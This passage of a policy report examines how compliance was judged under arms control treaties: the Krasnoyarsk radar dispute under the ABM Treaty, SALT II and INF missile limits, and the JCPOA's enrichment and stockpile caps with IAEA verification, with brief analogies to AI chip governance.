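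The numerical limit played little part in the dispute either. A Daryal station has a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 metres and a separate receiving antenna of 80 by 80 metres, and Agreed Statement F does not specify which area to use. With the smaller area, the station would reach the limit of three million watt-square metres at an average emitted power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses. With the larger, it would reach the limit at less than 500 watts. No radar built to detect warheads thousands of kilometres away emits so little power, so an analyst could be confident that the station was over the limit without measuring its emissions.

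### Satellites or warheads

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking satellites and manned spacecraft. If so, its position and direction were irrelevant, because Article VI(b) covered only early-warning radars and Agreed Statement F exempted radars for space tracking. President Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* accepted this reading of the rules, so the legal question became what the radar was for. The message listed space tracking and national technical means as the only functions the treaty would permit for a large phased-array radar with that location and direction.

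The radar's direction was good evidence of its purpose. Lewis argued that, facing that way, the radar was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. The Los Angeles Times (1988) added that the station was identical to half a dozen others that stood legally on the Soviet periphery. If those stations were designed for early warning, this one probably was too.

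The inference was strong but not conclusive, because the same radar can do both early warning and space tracking. American early-warning radars of the Pave Paws type also track objects in space. Podvig writes that Soviet engineers developed their first early-warning radars from space-surveillance models, and that the 1972 plan for the network called for its radars to track satellites as well. The Krasnoyarsk station would probably have tracked some satellites whatever its main purpose. The exemption did not require space tracking to be a radar's only or even main purpose.

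Some Western analysts took the Soviet explanation seriously. Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, reported that a preliminary British assessment called it "plausible", and that some American intelligence experts thought the station's position and direction might suit satellites the Soviet Union planned to launch. But even these analysts thought the station's most likely purpose was early warning. They believed the Soviet Union had built two stations on the northern tundra, found that it could not maintain them there, and moved inland to be near the Trans-Siberian Railway. By their account, the station was still a violation, but a less sinister one than the Reagan administration feared.

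Administration officials also charged that the station could serve as a "battle manager", tracking warheads and directing interceptors against them. They argued that an inland site made little sense for early warning because it would lose about 6 of the 22 minutes of notice before a submarine-launched missile arrived. This argument is weak if the sceptics were right about the tundra, since a working station that gives about 16 minutes of warning is better than an abandoned one that would have given 22. The officials admitted that there were no interceptors nearby, and the sceptics added that the station had no protection against attack. The administration replied that the Soviet Union could add both later, and photographs of the existing site could not disprove this.

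| Question | What photographs showed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| How far inland was it? | About 800 km from the Mongolian border | Nothing that mattered |
| Which way did it face? | Northeast, across Siberia | Nothing that mattered |
| Was its potential above three million? | The size of the antennas | The average power, though it was almost certainly high enough |
| Was it for early warning? | A match with known early-warning stations | Whether it was also, or mainly, for tracking satellites |
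| Would it direct interceptors? | No interceptors and no protection against attack | What the Soviet Union might add later |

Podvig's history supports those who doubted that the station was a battle-management radar. The 1979 plan listed it as an early-warning radar, and its loss left a gap in coverage to the northeast.

### From denial to demolition

Soviet officials knew that their public explanation was false. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that the station contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland. He wrote that its purpose was to watch for missiles from the northeast, and that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans it was for space tracking.

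The Soviet public position changed slowly. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress tour the unfinished buildings, and the visitors thought the work looked shoddy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. Construction stopped the next month. In October 1988 Moscow announced that it would hand the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences as an international space research centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Criticizes Soviets for Failing to Comply With Arms Pacts*. This would have given the radar an exempt purpose without moving it. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar.

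Six years therefore passed between detection and admission, even though the radar's place and direction were clear from the start. The space-tracking exemption explains part of the delay. Without it, Moscow would have lost its main explanation and could have defended a radar of that size at that site only as a national technical means of verification. The parties could have kept the exemption and required each other to declare space-tracking radars before building them. In 1978 they agreed to the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, which required notice of any new missile-defence test range within 30 days of the start of construction. They made no such rule for radars, so Moscow could give its explanation after the satellite had found the building.

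The dispute was also political. The United States could have declared a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. An internal options paper in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak, and that the right to respond would lose political force over time. In an October 1988 speech, Reagan said that the dispute blocked any new agreement with the Soviet Union, although the two countries had signed the treaty on ground-launched missiles only the year before. Pike and Rich (1984), analysts at FAS, had thought the radar was an isolated case that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

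Lewis thought the treaty had succeeded in exposing the violation long before it could matter militarily. In 1983 the station was still about four years from operation, and it would have needed interceptors and further radars before it could defend anything. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, agreed that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The Soviet Union also had little to gain from the violation, since two smaller stations in legal positions could have done the same job, according to *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*.

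### Thule, Fylingdales and Vardø

The Soviet leadership also complained about American radars. A memorandum of 21 November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, lists a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and another under construction at Fylingdales in England. Both were early-warning radars outside American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising stations that had been there before 1972.

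Here both sides agreed on the place and purpose of the radars but disputed the meaning of "in the future" in Article VI(b). The Department of State had written to Nixon in 1972 that the clause would prevent new early-warning radars in third countries but would not affect existing ones. Neither the clause nor the letter settled whether a new phased-array radar at an old site was an existing station or a new one. Article VII expressly allowed modernisation and replacement, but only of ABM systems and their components, and the United States did not regard these radars as either. The Soviet complaint was therefore stronger than the American reply suggested, and a sentence on replacements would have prevented it.

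Moscow tried to use the argument in negotiations. The memorandum describes Soviet proposals to mothball all three radars and have both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, it suggests dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty. Soviet officials had earlier made a weaker countercharge, that new American radars in Texas and Georgia could cover much of the United States, but Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* noted that both were on the periphery, as the treaty required.

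In 2000 the roles were reversed, and Russia accused the United States of violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Vardø in northern Norway, 60 kilometres from the Russian border. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported that American and Norwegian officials said the station, called Globus II, tracked space debris. The Russian Defence Ministry said it tracked Russian missile tests and would become part of an American missile defence. A Russian general argued that anyone who wanted to watch debris would have built near the equator, not next to a missile test site. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence radar specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with him about the location and thought the station violated the spirit of the treaty.

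The general inferred the radar's purpose from its position, as American officials had done with Krasnoyarsk. But even if he was right about the missile tests, the station might have been legal, because watching another country's tests is a normal use of national technical means, which the treaty protected. Only an intention to use the radar for missile defence would clearly have broken the rules, and Norway's defence minister declined to discuss its intelligence role because it was classified. Postol suggested tearing the station down or switching it off during Russian tests. Switching it off would have changed the dispute from what the radar was for to whether it was transmitting at a certain time, which Russian receivers might have been able to check.

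### Replacing a capability with numbers

The capability clause caused a longer argument. In 1972 the American delegation announced its own list of what it would count as testing in an ABM mode, which included firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. The two sides agreed on a joint definition in 1978, but it was partly circular. For example, an ABM launcher counted as tested in an ABM mode if it had launched an ABM interceptor, but the treaty defined an ABM interceptor partly as one of a type tested in an ABM mode.

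The Pentagon also used a rough numerical test internally. If a trial involved a target faster than 2 kilometres per second or an interception above 40 kilometres, officials looked more closely at whether it was lawful. Exceeding either figure was not in itself a violation.

The clause became a practical problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defences against such missiles. The treaty did not limit these defences as long as they could not stop strategic missiles too. But the 1972 agreements had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s, China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, and a defence that could stop it might have counted as an illegal defence against strategic missiles.

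American negotiators proposed that the treaty apply only to systems that had destroyed a test target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia proposed a threshold of 3 kilometres per second and wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors too, because a system might be able to hit a strategic missile without ever having been tested against one. Any rule based on demonstrated performance has this weakness, because a party can keep the tests easy and still have the capability.

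They signed a compromise in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a system complied automatically if its tests stayed within three numbers:

- the interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second;
- the target flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second;
- the target's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

The parties agreed on rules for applying the numerical limits. Speeds were measured relative to the Earth, and a missile tested even once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches. The parties also agreed to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 kilometres per second.

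The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster interceptors. It set the same limits on their targets as the first statement but did not guarantee that a system within those limits was legal. Each country still decided whether its own system complied, and the others could only raise concerns. The Congressional Research Service found that some Russians read this as requiring joint agreement before deployment, while the Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto. The US Army's most advanced system, with an interceptor speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second, fell under the first statement. Two options for a naval system, at 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second, fell under the second. The capability clause therefore still applied to the systems that worried Russia most, and the numerical limits settled only the easier cases.

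The statements never took effect. According to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty allowed the United States to leave six months later.

### Are location clauses easier to judge?

The ABM Treaty allows an unusually direct comparison of location and capability limits, since the two clauses are in the same article and bound the same two countries. The location clause was much easier to apply to the facts. American analysts knew in 1983 where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, and they and a Soviet official both concluded from those two facts that it violated the clause. Applying the capability clause took an American list, a joint definition and a set of numbers over 25 years, and the hardest cases remained unsettled.

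A location clause still needs interpretation. The parties may disagree about which objects it covers, as they did over Thule and Fylingdales. Its meaning can also change when borders do. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left five of its early-warning radars outside Russia: two in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, these radars would no longer have been on its own territory. Negotiators proposed treating Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together as the successor, but this did not cover the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan.

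The most serious weakness of Article VI(b) was that it applied only to radars with a particular purpose. Compliance with a location clause is easier to judge if the clause covers every object of a recognisable kind, as with limits on where Iran could enrich uranium or proposals to confine AI chips to monitored sites. The ABM Treaty could have required every phased-array radar above three million watt-square metres to stand on the periphery and face outward, except those in the permitted defence areas and at test ranges. This rule would have ended the argument about Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Both countries could still have tracked satellites, as the Pave Paws radars did from the edge of the United States. The exemption for national technical means would have been harder to give up, because a radar that monitors another country's missile tests may have to stand near that country, as the one at Vardø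 did.

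## Missile limits: the 5 percent rule and the 500-kilometre range

A missile's weight and range are harder for outsiders to establish than the existence of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites could photograph. Outsiders have to infer them from test flights, and the country that conducts the tests has the best data. Two treaties set numerical limits on them, and both led to disputes that inspectors did not settle. Under one, the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden new missile, and under the other it accused Russia of building a missile that could fly too far.

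### How different is a new missile?

SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear forces. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would observe it. The treaty capped the number of launchers and restricted new intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 kilometres. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article from the 1980s, the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one new type each, which left room for the planned American MX missile.

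The negotiators then had to decide when a redesigned missile became a new one. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains the rule they agreed. A missile was new if it differed from the ICBMs tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in the type of fuel (liquid or solid) in any stage, or by more than 5 percent in any of these measurements:

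- its length;
- its largest diameter;
- its launch-weight, which is the weight of the fully loaded missile;
- its throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys.

This margin was smaller than the error in American estimates. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper critical of the treaty, reported that the United States knew the volumes of existing Soviet ICBMs only to within about 10 percent. The paper compared this with a permitted 5 percent growth in volume, but the rule limited length and diameter separately. A missile 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume, although its launch-weight could grow by only 5 percent.

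The criticism still holds after the correction. Suppose analysts know the throw-weights of an old missile and its replacement to within 10 percent each, and the replacement is really 5 percent heavier, which is legal. Their estimates could put the replacement anywhere from 14 percent lighter to 28 percent heavier. Analysts could therefore detect a large breach but not a small one, as with readings of nuclear tests near 150 kilotons.

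The rule also needed a baseline, but SALT II's agreed data base listed only numbers of launchers and bombers, such as the 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, and did not include any missile's size or weight. The parties defined the baseline more carefully for the one new type each could build. Its measurements had to stabilize during testing, and after the 25th launch (or the last one before deployment, if that came sooner) they could not change by more than 5 percent. For missiles already in service, each side relied on its own figures for the other's weapons.

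### The SS-25 and the SS-13

The Soviet Union declared the missile known in the West as the SS-24 as its one new type. In early 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a mobile missile with a single warhead. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 was therefore legal only if it differed from the SS-13 by no more than 5 percent.

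In its first public finding, a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration called the evidence on the SS-25 "somewhat ambiguous" and the missile a "probable violation" (Reagan Library, 1984). In December 1985, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a presidential directive, cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests that the missile's throw-weight made it a second new type. Washington Times reporter Gertz (1986) wrote that the administration's report counted more than 20 test flights and gave the SS-25's warhead weight as 50 percent greater than the SS-13's.

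If that figure referred to throw-weight, the SS-25 was legal only if the SS-13's real throw-weight was at least 43 percent above the American estimate. An error of that size would be surprising, but American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields had been further off, and the treaty contained no agreed figure for the SS-13. The charge was probably right, though outsiders could not check it.

The administration's second argument didn't depend on the SS-13. SALT II required that, on an existing type of missile with one re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle make up at least half of the throw-weight. Without this rule, a country could deploy a missile with plenty of spare capacity and quickly add more warheads. If the SS-25 was an existing type, as Moscow claimed, the rule applied to it. American analysts had usable data from only one test, in 1983, and calculated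 that the SS-25's re-entry vehicle made up less than half of its throw-weight.

Moscow therefore appeared to be in breach whichever way it classified the missile. But the second charge rested on one measurement, which analysts could not check against another flight. The rule covered tests as well as deployment, so one accurate measurement would have been enough to prove a breach.

The Soviet government denied the accusation. TASS claimed in June 1985 that Reagan knew there was no second new type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. In October, after the US Secretary of Defense called the deployment an "unquestionable violation", a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that no deployment had breached the treaty.

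The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) held that Moscow was obviously exploiting loopholes, but that the United States could prove few if any of its charges. It also doubted that the missile mattered much, because SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985 and the Soviet Union would gain at most a few years' lead on a second ICBM. Many American defence specialists even welcomed a mobile missile of this kind, because it is hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so gives its owner less reason to fire early in a crisis. The 5 percent rule banned any second new missile, regardless of whether it made war more or less likely.

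### Encrypted test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration, engine pressure and fuel flow to its engineers. These signals are called telemetry. The other side can record them too, and can use them to estimate throw-weight. The calculation starts from Newton's second law:

mass = thrust ÷ acceleration

Suppose that the last stage produces a thrust of 60,000 newtons and that, as its fuel runs out, it accelerates at 30 metres per second squared. The remaining mass is then 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is the other 1,000. If the analyst's figure for acceleration is 5 percent too low, the estimated mass rises to 2,105 kilograms and the estimated throw-weight to 1,105. Subtracting the weight of the stage roughly doubles the percentage error, to more than 10 percent, so an analyst needs very good data to apply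 a 5 percent rule. Radar can track the acceleration from outside, but telemetry is a much better source for the thrust.

The Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* claimed that the Soviets encrypted more than 90 percent of the SS-25's test data to hide that the missile was new. The motive is plausible, but engineers also have ordinary reasons to keep a new weapon's performance secret.

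SALT II let each party encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. *SALT Shakers*, another press article of the time, explains that the clause was so vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a list of signals that had to stay open would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. Any American complaint would have raised the same problem, because to show that a particular encrypted signal impeded verification, the United States would have had to explain how it would have used that signal.

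Encryption and the loss of American listening posts in Iran made the analysis harder, but it is not clear how much delay encryption caused. With an earlier missile, the SS-19, American intelligence needed about two years of largely unencrypted tests before it was confident enough to question Moscow about the missile's size. With the SS-25, the Reagan administration announced a probable violation within a year of the first test and a definite one within three. This may reflect the administration's readiness to accuse more than the quality of its data.

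The Soviet Union had already deployed the missile by the time of the definite finding. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, citing Soviet violations as his main reason. That November the US Air Force deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. The *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* records that Moscow had not corrected any of the violations the United States alleged.

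The two countries wrote better rules for START I in 1991. With few exceptions, the treaty banned the encryption of telemetry from missile tests and required each side to give the other its recordings. It also widened the margin, so that a missile with more throw-weight counted as a new type only if the increase was at least 21 percent and the length of the first stage had changed by at least 5 percent. Analysts could therefore combine an estimate of throw-weight with a length that inspectors could measure.

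### A ban that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 instead banned missiles by name, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and required both countries to destroy them all within three years. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

The negotiators chose methods of destruction that were easy to observe. Under the procedures in the Reagan Library (1987) text of the treaty, crews burned or blew up the stages of a Pershing II and sliced the body of a cruise missile lengthwise. They cut each launcher vehicle into two roughly equal pieces, at a point where the pieces could not simply be bolted back together. An inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items beforehand, could look inside the canisters, and signed a statement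 afterwards. The owner could first remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, so the treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed.

If a country stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the counting rules treated the longest stage as a whole missile. A launch canister for an intermediate-range missile counted as a missile unless its owner could prove that it was empty. Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections of declared bases and support sites over 13 years. American inspectors could also watch the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk around the clock, because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from the SS-20. For up to three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and leave the missiles in view of satellites.

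For the missiles on the list, the limit was zero. A single SS-20 found anywhere after the deadline would have been a breach, and inspectors would not have had to weigh it or watch it fly to establish that. Under SALT II, by contrast, an inspector who saw an SS-25 could not have known whether it was legal without also knowing its throw-weight and that of the SS-13.

But a list of names cannot cover missiles that nobody has built yet. To stop the two countries from replacing the SS-20 with something similar, the treaty also set a numerical limit, banning any other ground-launched missile with a range from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

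### Two definitions of range

The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc. If the treaty did not list a ballistic missile's type by name, its range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. Other countries could observe this with their own sensors, so they did not have to guess what the missile might do. However, the owner chose the tests, so a ballistic missile that could reach 2,000 kilometres was legal if its owner never tested it beyond 450. It was also legal if its owner had once flown it 5,600 kilometres, even if every later flight covered 2,000.

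A cruise missile flies on wings, under power, for most of its journey. The treaty defined its range as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its path over the Earth's surface. This closed the first loophole, because testing a long-range cruise missile only over short distances could not make it legal. But it replaced an observed distance with the distance the missile could fly, which depends on fuel, engine, weight, speed and height.

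Suppose a cruise missile burns 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilometre. With 96 kilograms of usable fuel it can fly 480 kilometres and is legal, but another 4 kilograms would extend its range to 500 kilometres, which is banned. An observer who sees it fly 480 kilometres learns only that its range is at least that long. One flight of 900 kilometres would therefore prove that the missile exceeds the limit, but any number of flights under 500 kilometres would leave its compliance unproven.

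### The 9M729

The State Department first declared in 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, and it repeated the finding every year through 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States told Russia which companies had built the missile and its launcher, and gave it the history and coordinates of the tests. In November 2017 an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729.

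On 30 November 2018, the US director of national intelligence described the tests in a press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and had finished a full set of flight tests by 2015. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

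Each kind of test could look legal by itself. Navies often test their missiles on land, so the treaty did not count a cruise missile as ground-launched if it flew from a fixed launcher used only for tests. A long flight from such a launcher was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and a short flight from a mobile launcher was legal for a short-range missile. But the treaty treated every missile of a type as having a banned range if one ground-launched missile of that type did. Russia was in breach if both launchers had fired the same type of missile and it was meant for use on land.

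The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this may partly explain why the Obama administration never released a "smoking gun". No single recording would have shown the violation, because the United States had to prove that the two sets of tests involved the same missile, which Coats said closely resembled others that the same design bureau was developing. The treaty's article on counting rules had no equivalent of the 5 percent rule for deciding when two similar cruise missiles were different types.

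Coats presented conclusions without the tracking data behind them, so the public had to trust American intelligence. But his account is detailed, and NATO's other members endorsed the finding in December 2018. Russia's conduct also counts against it. According to Coats, Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States had published its name, and it never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. He added that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the tests. As with telemetry, releasing the evidence might have persuaded outsiders, but it could also have shown Russia what to hide next time.

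On 23 January 2019 the Russian Defence Ministry invited journalists and foreign military attachés to see the 9M729 missile's launcher and launch canister at a park outside Moscow. The United States and several of its allies did not attend. A Russian general said that the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres, 4 percent below the 500-kilometre limit. Some AI chips were later designed to fall below an American export limit by a similarly small margin.

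They would not have learned the range by attending. A canister's dimensions show roughly how large a missile could fit inside, but not how much of the missile is fuel tank or how efficient its engine is. Even if the Russians had opened the missile, visitors could not have known whether it was the version that had flown from the fixed launcher. Inspectors would have needed to choose a missile from a deployed unit, measure its tank and engine, and perhaps watch it fly until the fuel ran out. But the treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001, before Russia is thought to have begun work on the missile.

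The United States demanded that Russia destroy every 9M729 missile and its launcher, which inspectors could have verified by counting. Russia refused, denying that the missile was illegal. It also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In February 2019 the United States gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty, and both countries suspended their obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres, using the same kind of launcher that Russia had complained about.

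### The moratorium

After the American announcement, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer, saying that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Coats had reported several battalions by late 2018. Whether Russia was keeping its promise depended on the missile's disputed range, which no inspections were in place to check. Russia was keeping its word if the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, but had broken the moratorium from the start if it could fly more than 500 kilometres.

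In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

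In October 2025, Reuters quoted Ukrainian officials as saying that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they identified the missile correctly, its range is now far above the old limit. That would strongly support the American charge, but it would not prove what the version displayed in 2019 could do.

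## Iran's enrichment and stockpile limits

In the missile disputes, outsiders had to infer the restricted quantity from test flights. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, IAEA inspectors could visit the plants every day and weigh and sample the restricted material themselves.

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the limits took effect on 16 January 2016. The JCPOA's *Annex I* contains four main numbers:

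- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, for 15 years.
- It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years.
- It could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its Natanz plant, for 10 years.
- It would export any heavy water beyond its needs, which the text estimated at 130 tonnes.

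Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges that partly separate the two forms. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. Heavy water is used in a different route to a bomb. It lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such a reactor is a good source of plutonium.

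### A year's warning

The negotiators wanted more warning if Iran tried to build a bomb. A public summary of the deal from Senator Manchin's office defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The deal would lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade. Breakout time excludes the time needed to build a weapon from the material.

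Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The work needed is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the weights in kilograms of the product, the waste and the natural uranium fed in, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Suppose one bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, and the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Making that much 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU.

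Making 838 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent takes about 3,900 SWU. Raising it to 90 percent takes only another 1,460, so 73 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent. The share is 92 percent for uranium at 20 percent and 98 percent for uranium at 60 percent. These figures assume that the second stage leaves waste at the natural concentration, which can be reused as feed. If the plant strips that waste to 0.3 percent as well, the share at 3.67 percent is 64 percent. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent, 26 of them remain, so most of the unwanted atoms have been removed before the uranium is fit even for a power reactor.

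Analysts commonly credit an IR-1 with about 0.9 SWU a year, which gives 5,060 of them about 4,550. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contain 202.8 kilograms of uranium, which already hold about 940 SWU. To finish a bomb's worth, Iran would have had to do the remaining 4,420:

| IR-1 centrifuges | Stock of gas at 3.67% | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 11.6 months |
| 5,060 | 10,000 kg | 3.8 months |
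| 10,120 | 300 kg | 5.8 months |
| 10,120 | 10,000 kg | 1.9 months |

The last row is close to Iran's position before the deal, when it was running about 10,000 centrifuges and held about 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. Neither cap alone would have brought the breakout time close to a year. The estimate in the first row is uncertain, because the time falls to 10.5 months if an IR-1 centrifuge actually performs 1 SWU a year.

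Other numbers would also have met the one-year target, such as a stock of 500 kilograms with about 4,340 centrifuges. The annex describes the 5,060 machines as 30 cascades "in their current configurations", which suggests that the negotiators fitted the target to equipment already in place. The 3.67 percent ceiling suited reactor fuel, including the fuel for a redesigned research reactor at Arak. It also supported the breakout estimate by limiting how much enrichment work could have gone into each kilogram. The 130-tonne heavy water limit was based on an estimate of what Iran's reactors and laboratories needed, not on breakout time. It would fall to 90 tonnes once the Arak reactor was running.

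A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment capacity only while they are all of one type. Iran's newer models were several times as powerful, and its plans allowed for them after the tenth year. The parties therefore agreed on a method for measuring each type's output in separative work units (SWU), set out in *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. They would have used the measured SWU per machine to calculate Iran's capacity in years 11 to 13.

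### How inspectors measure uranium

Inspectors weigh the cylinders that hold the uranium gas and send small samples to a laboratory, which measures the proportion of uranium-235. Laboratory analysis is accurate but takes time. At Natanz the IAEA also had online enrichment monitors, which measure enrichment continuously without anyone opening the pipe. A detector on the pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, while other sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature to determine the total amount of uranium in the pipe. The enrichment level is the ratio of uranium-235 to total uranium.

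Seals and cameras show that nobody has touched material or equipment since an inspector last checked it, so the inspector doesn't have to measure it again. Iran put its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring, and electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors. The IAEA also tracked uranium ore concentrate and the rotor tubes and bellows Iran used to build centrifuges, so Iran would have needed secret supplies of both the concentrate and the parts to run a secret enrichment plant.

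Material accounting ties these measurements together. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, an operator lists all the nuclear material at a site by type, quantity, location and form, and the IAEA compares the list with its own data. (She suggests a similar inventory for the chips in a data centre.) The central calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

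The difference is rarely exactly zero, because scales and laboratories make errors and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Analysts therefore check whether it is larger than those errors can explain. For an enrichment plant, the IAEA expects the difference to have a standard deviation of about 0.2 percent of the material handled.

Whether an accounting error of 0.2 percent is acceptable depends on the size of the plant. The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. Iran's permitted centrifuges could process about eight tonnes of natural uranium a year. An error of 0.2 percent is 16 kilograms of that uranium, which contains only about 0.1 kilograms of uranium-235.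 At a commercial plant a thousand times larger, the same percentage error would be more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, so accounting alone could miss the loss of a significant quantity.

### The excesses and exemptions of 2016

Iran first exceeded one of the four limits a month after the deal took effect. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records a heavy-water stock of 130.9 tonnes on 17 February. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and the shipment had left Iran by 24 February.

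Iran exceeded the heavy water limit again in the autumn. IAEA inspectors found 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The agency's director general raised his concern with Iran on 2 November, and on 8 November inspectors found 130.1 tonnes. The excess was less than a tenth of a percent, or about two days' output at the plant's nominal capacity. Iran exported 11 tonnes on 19 November, and the IAEA verified the amount at its destination on 6 December (IAEA 2017).

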